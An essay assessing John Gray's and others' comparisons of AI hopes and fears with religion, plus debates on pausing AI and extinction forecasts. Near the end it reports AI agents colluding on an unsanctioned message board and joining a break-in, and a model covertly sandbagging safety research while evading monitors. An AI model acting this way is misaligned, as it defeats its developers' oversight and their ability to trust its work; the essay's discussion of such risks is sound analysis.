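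Gray thinks that if AI did set off a nuclear war, the war would be more likely to destroy the machines than the human species, since data centres need electricity and fresh water. He imagines survivors living pre-modern lives and scavenging among the ruins. He presents this as short of extinction, but a permanent collapse would still count as an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. The argument also assumes that the machines would cause the war by accident. A system able to plan ahead would have good reason to avoid a war that cut off its own power supply.

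### One god or many?

Gray still calls two beliefs about AI religious, one of which is that AI will save humanity. In *The new age of magical thinking*, a review of a history of Renaissance magicians, Gray (2024) accepts that there is no preordained limit to what science can do about ageing or hunger. But armies have gone on using hunger as a weapon even though farmers have learned to grow far more food. He thinks the remedies for such evils, where they exist, are ethical and political.

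He applies the same reasoning to the business plan that Hassabis wrote with his colleague Mustafa Suleyman. By Mallaby's account, they argued that society's problems had become too complex for human brains, so the solution was artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability in all areas. Gray answers that the difficulty is disagreement over what counts as a problem, not complexity. Some people see a rising divorce rate as family breakdown and others as women's freedom, and a more intelligent machine cannot settle which it is. This is a good reason not to expect salvation from AI, but it leaves plenty of room for smaller hopes. Hardly anyone disputes that cancer is a problem, and Gray praises Hassabis's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for helping medical research.

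The other belief is that AI will culminate in one planetary mind. In 2023 Gray called the idea that evolution leads to "a single godlike intelligence" a leftover from monotheism. In 2026 he wrote that people who look to AI for salvation are searching for a *deus absconditus*, the hidden God of theology. His 2011 essay in The New York Review of Books had already mentioned Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) and H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938), which both anticipated a collective human mind. Gray himself expects "a pantheon of contending gods", AI systems that serve rival powers and may wreck one another.

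His objection works against anyone who thinks that evolution naturally leads to a single mind, but the usual arguments that one AI system could gain a decisive lead do not assume this. They rest on three advantages: a machine can work much faster than its human rivals; a developer with enough hardware can run a million copies of a capable program, whereas a company cannot copy a brilliant engineer; and AI could improve itself, leading to Good's intelligence explosion.

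Self-improvement matters most here because it could turn a small lead into a large one, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose one system is 10 per cent more capable than its rival. If each improves at a rate proportional to its own capability, both grow exponentially and the lead stays at 10 per cent. But if each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, because a better system is also better at making improvements, the lead grows. By the time the rival is ten times as capable as when it started, the leader is eleven times as capable as the rival. The outcome depends on which growth law is closer to the truth and whether the rival can catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, and the history of monotheism doesn't help settle either question.

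Gray's forecast of warring machines also has support that doesn't depend on comparisons with religion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI." If these actors stay close in capability, several powerful systems are more likely than one. This is a better argument than Gray's claim that belief in one supreme machine is suspect because it resembles belief in one God. By that reasoning, his own forecast would be suspect too, since warring machines resemble Homer's gods.

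His forecast is also in tension with his claim that AI is escaping control. He says that any disaster will come from systems "serving opposed geopolitical agendas", but a system that reliably serves a government's agenda is under somebody's control. Both dangers can exist at once, since generals might control their weapons well enough to start a war but not well enough to stop it. However, the two dangers call for different precautions. Better control over each system would reduce the risk that machines act on their own, but it might also make them more useful to an aggressor.

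### Is there a "we"?

Gray thinks that nobody can remove the danger he describes. He held this view before he wrote his essays on AI. In a passage from *Straw Dogs* (2002) quoted in Farnam Street's *John Gray*, he called technology "an event that has befallen the world" and denied that humankind could control it. In Conversations with Tyler he repeated his reason, which is that a species is not an agent, so anyone who speaks of what humanity should do is making a category error. In 2023 he concluded that there was "no chance of any pause" in AI development, and in 2026 that "There is no 'we' that could halt the process". He praised Hassabis for declining to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

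That prediction was right, as the laboratories did not pause. But Gray conflates a claim about what humanity is with a forecast of what governments and companies will do. The claim does not imply the forecast, as rival states showed when they worked together to eradicate smallpox.

States did much the same with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments with conflicting interests agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, and every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

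AI is harder to restrain than the chemicals banned by the ozone treaty. Manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and no army expected them to help win a war. AI promises enormous profits and military power, and air monitoring cannot detect a forbidden training run as it can a banned chemical. Gray could also point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale. The ozone treaty refutes the claim that humanity cannot restrain a technology because it is not an agent, but it does not show that governments will restrain AI.

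In July 2026, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Gray would agree, but the employees took this pressure as a reason to ask the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause.

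Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if they do. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a laboratory that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is better whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. Now suppose inspectors catch every racer and impose a fine of 2. Racing alone then yields 2 and racing together yields minus 1, so slowing down is better whatever the other does. If the inspectors catch only one racer in three, the average fine drops to about 0.7 and racing is again the better choice. With these invented numbers, the outcome depends on inspection and penalties, and the two laboratories never have to become a "we". Somebody must still create and pay the inspectors, and Gray's pessimism about governments is most persuasive on this point.

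Amodei went further than the employees in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favourably. Axios later reported that Hassabis had also backed the call, only months after Gray praised him for refusing "the illusory prospect" of curbing AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

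Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Gray made a similar point in 2024, when he wrote that humanity's supposed power over nature is really "the power of some human beings over others". This is a fair warning about any plan the leading companies write for themselves, and an argument for having someone else police them.

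Governments followed in November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in connection with it, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The official text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), comes close to Gray's premise when it states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and it treats this as grounds for cooperation. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

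By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a binding international limit on AI development, roughly as Gray predicted. His stronger claim, that nobody can steer AI, looks wrong. Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Several American states have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of those laws urged the laboratories to slow down together. These controls are small and partial, and they may prove inadequate, but Gray's argument rules them out. If enough people accepted it, nobody would try to build the means of inspection that a larger agreement would need.

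### Conscious machines

Gray thinks machines could become conscious. His reason, in both 2023 and 2026, is that human minds evolved in a material world, so matter can be aware. He likes to quote the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, who wrote that we know matter can think "because we ourselves are matter that thinks". In his 2026 essay he answers the objection that feelings require a living body with sense organs. He argues that an octopus has a body very unlike a human one and surely has an inner life, and that robots will soon have bodies and sensors too. He thinks people resist the idea of conscious machines because theism taught them that only humans have souls.

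Leopardi's remark shows that some matter thinks, but not that silicon can. The philosopher John Searle, who was not a theist, held that consciousness is a biological process like digestion and that running a program is not enough to produce it. He may have been wrong, but Gray cannot dismiss his view as a leftover from religion. The octopus doesn't settle much either, since it shares neurons and a long evolutionary history with other animals. Gray's argument is a reason to keep an open mind, but it does not support his further claim that it "cannot be long" before machines have feelings.

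Gray's argument about the dangers of AI depends little on whether AI is conscious. Agents that break into a company to raise their test score are a problem whether or not they feel anything. Consciousness matters to Gray because of what he calls a "metaphysical shock", the discovery that humans are not special.

Gray is ready to believe in conscious machines, but he denies that an uploaded copy of a person would be that person. The two views are consistent because a copy could be fully conscious and still be somebody else, as an identical twin is. Gray's reason, he told Big Think, is that most of a person's creativity comes from parts of the mind that are not conscious. An upload would capture only the conscious parts and would be a "thinned-out cartoon" of the original.

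That is a good objection to a partial copy, but Kurzweil proposes to record the pattern of the whole brain, which would include the unconscious processes. In 2017 Gray also doubted that an upload would be conscious. But he has not explained why a running machine that reproduces everything a human brain does could not have feelings if robots can acquire them from metal bodies and sensors.

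## How have others applied the religious comparison to AI, and what are the replies?

Few of the people who compare AI with religion took the idea from Gray. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn engaged with him directly in a Boston Review piece on *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015) and two other books about technology. According to *Three visions of technological progress* on e-flux Conversations, Gray's book was the wisest of the three because it reflected on how little technology changes human nature.

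Most other writers who have compared AI to religion reached views similar to Gray's independently. The historian Nils Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) starts from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring the final verdict of history into the present. The political scientist Henry Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* starts from a French utopian of two centuries ago. The religion scholar Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared books on robotics with ancient scripture three years before Gray published *The Immortalization Commission*. Since these writers worked separately, the resemblance to religion is probably real and not just a quirk of Gray's, though they disagree about what follows from it.

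### Evolution in place of God

Geraci identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Believers feel alienated in the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same three elements in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, draws evidence for the comparison from Moravec and Kurzweil. Both lament the limits of the brain, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. Both hope for mind uploading and an intelligent universe. They expect uploaded minds to live eventually in cyberspace, where Kurzweil says "a virtual body will do just fine", and they expect the dead to be resurrected through simulation.

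Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution to bring about the new world, as ancient believers relied on God. Kurzweil claims in his "Law of Accelerating Returns" that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially, so the Singularity has to come. This is the most useful part of Geraci's comparison, because it identifies a claim that readers can check. Computing power did grow exponentially for decades, but trends can stop. Warnings about AI don't require the Singularity to be inevitable, since people can sensibly guard against a danger that may never arrive.

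Geraci also says that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic religion that pervades Western culture. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the buddha-nature within them". People there could give robots a religious meaning without hoping to leave their bodies. The contrast suggests that religious background affects the stories people tell about machines, though Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

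Geraci wanted the public to debate promises like Kurzweil's openly because they influence funding and policy, "whether or not they are plausible", and he doesn't use the religious comparison to refute them. He mainly studies hopeful authors, so he offers little evidence about people who fear that AI will kill them.

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) acknowledge Syed Mustafa Ali's criticism that Geraci missed the history and politics of race and colonialism. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make race much more central to their account.

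### One faith or several?

In 2023 Torres and Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven overlapping beliefs and communities:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism, the 1990s movement that grew up around Max More's idea of open-ended improvement;
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about;
- cosmism, in a modern form that hopes humans will merge with technology and spread through space;
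- Rationalism, a community that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres and Gebru argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the race to build AGI as an attempt to fulfil a "grand eschatological vision" of posthumans colonising the universe.

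Torres restated the theory in 2026 in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, comparing the Singularity to the Rapture, visions of AI catastrophe to the final judgment, and cryonics to resurrection. On this account, the people who want to halt AI and the people who want to speed it up share one faith, and their dispute is a "clash of eschatologies". Torres left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later became an "ardent apostate" from that too.

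The best evidence for the bundle is biographical. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and early backers included people with ties to effective altruism. These links show that the beliefs helped to create the companies, but not that they keep the AI race going, since profit and national rivalry could do that on their own.

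The link with eugenics is a weaker criticism. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, replied to Torres in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She accepts the connection and notes that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that it would become an "orthodox religious tenet of the future". But eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and the discipline of statistics developed alongside it, so the association is too widespread to discredit one group in particular. Van Geuns avoids the genetic fallacy by keeping the phrase "secular religion" as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people have placed their hopes.

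Farrell prefers to speak of rival sects, with rationalists who fear a godlike AI on one side and investors who worship progress on the other. He counts 113 uses of "we believe" in a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He compares the split to one among the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, who proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the sciences. The economist Friedrich Hayek later described how those followers broke into feuding factions.

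Both sides of the AI debate now use the comparison as an insult. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in 2026, Marc Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

Farrell mainly complains that the quarrel distracts from practical problems. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, the main event dealt with extinction and AI's great promise, while other questions were left to a side event called the "AI Fringe". But whether the organisers chose badly depends on how likely extinction is, and the religious comparison can't help us estimate that.

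*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, is the fullest reply to Torres. Brennan grants that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley leave unspoken, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a creed. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks delay kills sick children whom AI could have saved. An effective altruist may worry about AI and care nothing for transhumanism.

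Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, defends both transhumanism and the study of existential risk, but he doesn't hold the opinion of AI that his membership of the bundle would suggest. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he rejects as "unsupported nonsense" the idea that an AI which is the next step in evolution must exterminate us.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might drive humans extinct in 30 years worry about AI, people who don't think so worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is nearly right if the danger is close, but longtermism matters a good deal if the danger is remote.

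Torres, who also compares the movement to a secular religion, believes that any attempt to build the promised utopia will end in human extinction, and has supported a moratorium on AI research. Others have used the comparison to play down the danger of AI.

### Salvation, extinction and the five marks

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) says that AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" because they resemble older prophecies. Drawing on Geraci, Thelot finds six stages in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, technology is supposed to free people from their bodies, job losses cause the suffering, a superintelligence threatens everyone, and researchers rescue humanity by making it safe.

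The pattern is too loose to support that conclusion. The story of the ozone layer fits it about as well, with a polluted atmosphere, a scientific warning, skin cancers, a danger to life, a treaty and a recovery. Thelot's own secular example of a last-minute rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and a government that ignored every warning that fits the pattern would ignore a real asteroid too.

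Cohn's five marks of millenarian salvation are stricter. The table applies them to Kurzweil's Singularity, to the claim that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could cause extinction, and to the belief that AI will bring either utopia or doom.

| Cohn's mark | Kurzweil's Singularity | Misaligned AI could cause extinction | Utopia or doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes, it transforms the species | All share the fate, but nobody is saved | Yes, all are saved or lost together |
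| Terrestrial | Yes, in this universe, though partly in virtual worlds | It happens on earth, but offers no better life there | Yes, on earth or in space |
| Imminent | Yes, by 2045 | Sometimes, but the claim needs no date | Usually, within years or decades |
| Total | Yes, it ends nearly every human limit | The loss is total, but perfects nothing | Yes, in the utopian half |
| Miraculous | No, technology does the work | No | No |

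The extinction claim meets none of Cohn's five marks as he meant them, because they all describe how people picture salvation, and extinction is not salvation. Without the word "salvation", extinction would still fit three of the marks, since it would be collective, earthly and total. But a large enough asteroid impact would fit them too, and astronomers can track asteroids without being millenarians.

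The "utopia or doom" view is different because it restores the promise of salvation. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with "like nothing in between". Brennan, who knows the community well, told Religion News Service that many safety advocates think AI will be able either to kill everyone or to give people immortality without scarcity. Their belief is much like Kurzweil's, with an added risk of failure. Gilman treats superabundance and extinction as the same historical logic, which is fair to them but not to people like Gray, who take the danger seriously but expect no salvation.

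In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because the wicked lose and history turns out to have had a point, whereas extinction ends that order. It leaves a physical universe with nobody to care about right and wrong, and no tendency to produce such beings again. Moynihan argued in a 2020 book that the idea of extinction is distinctly modern, and that earlier writers had overlooked this by stressing its continuity with religion.

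Moynihan thinks the religious comparison partly applies to the AI debate. Late medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God had chosen to do, and they alarmed themselves with thought experiments about the first. Moynihan sees a parallel with the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. Following Blumenberg, he thinks Christianity left people with expectations that they stretch later ideas to satisfy, and he suspects that he did some of this himself at the end of his book.

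Moynihan worries most about the expectation that an aligned AI would give history a final, perfect state. This expectation could do practical harm, because a developer who believed that one machine could settle every moral question would have a reason to build it fast and make its answers permanent. A developer who expected people to keep revising their values would instead want a machine that they could correct. Moynihan recommends the second attitude, but still insists that the risks from AI are "very real".

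Critics can also look for a motive behind the fear of AI. Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, argues that Yudkowsky, whose brother died at 19, is really writing against death. That may explain why Yudkowsky took up the subject, but it doesn't rebut his argument, and Watkins admits he can't say whether AI will one day kill us all.

### Failed prophecies and failed forecasts

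Another objection is based on people's record of prediction, rather than on imagery or motive. In one version, which effective altruists debated in 2022, the long run of failed prophecies means that a new prediction of the end of the world deserves trust only if its method has a good record.

In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections from past climate models. All 17 correctly forecast warming, and 10 matched the observed rate.

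AI research had a poor track record. The mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that most people in the field were disappointed with what it had achieved in 25 years. Japan's trade ministry put about $850 million into its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 well short of its aims.

This argument implies that the philosopher Toby Ord had his priorities wrong in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change.

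Every prediction of human extinction that people can check will have failed, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. Human survival so far is therefore weak evidence against a danger that has only recently become possible. Failed predictions still count against a preacher who derives one date after another from scripture, because his method has failed each time.

The argument also compares different kinds of prediction. The successful climate projections were about temperature, and nobody has tested a projection of civilisation's collapse. The AI equivalent of a temperature projection is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do.

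Those forecasts were too optimistic for decades. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but no such intelligence existed by the end of 2023. More recently, forecasters have often underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would solve a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The median forecast was that the best system would solve about 13 per cent of them, and it solved 50 per cent.

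By late 2026 AI had gone far beyond math competition problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping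 with the research, which is the first step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The disappointments of 1973 and 1992 are now a poor guide to what AI can do.

Part of the track-record argument still applies to AI. A good theory can justify a forecast that has no record yet, but AI researchers have no theory of how a superintelligence would behave that is as well tested as the theory connecting carbon dioxide with temperature. Svante Arrhenius used an early version of that climate theory in 1896 to calculate that more carbon dioxide would warm the earth, decades before anyone had measured the warming.

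### From capability to catastrophe

A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis need not be dangerous. Capability leads to extinction only if people also lose control of a powerful system and the result is bad enough to kill everyone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) provides some evidence about control. It examines the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

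OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks when they were framed as safety research, against 16 per cent when they were framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. In both cases, AI systems acted against their developer's wishes and the developer's safeguards failed, but neither case came anywhere near killing anyone.

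The evidence for the last step is mostly opinion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must know best. He is right that training a model doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction, and there are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure. Ball also says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing", not the probabilities. But people still need to know whether the industry's safeguards work, however it has framed the story.

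An example with invented numbers shows how much the evidence of 2026 should change a person's mind. Suppose that in 2022 someone put the chance of AI becoming powerful enough to be a threat at 50 per cent, the chance of people then losing control of it at 40 per cent, and the chance of that loss of control ending in extinction at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of extinction. Certainty about the first step would raise the result to 4 per cent, and further proof of capability could not raise it any more. If the July break-in also raised the second figure to 60 per cent, the result would be 6 per cent. Someone who put the last step at 0.1 per cent could accept all the same evidence and arrive at 0.06 per cent.
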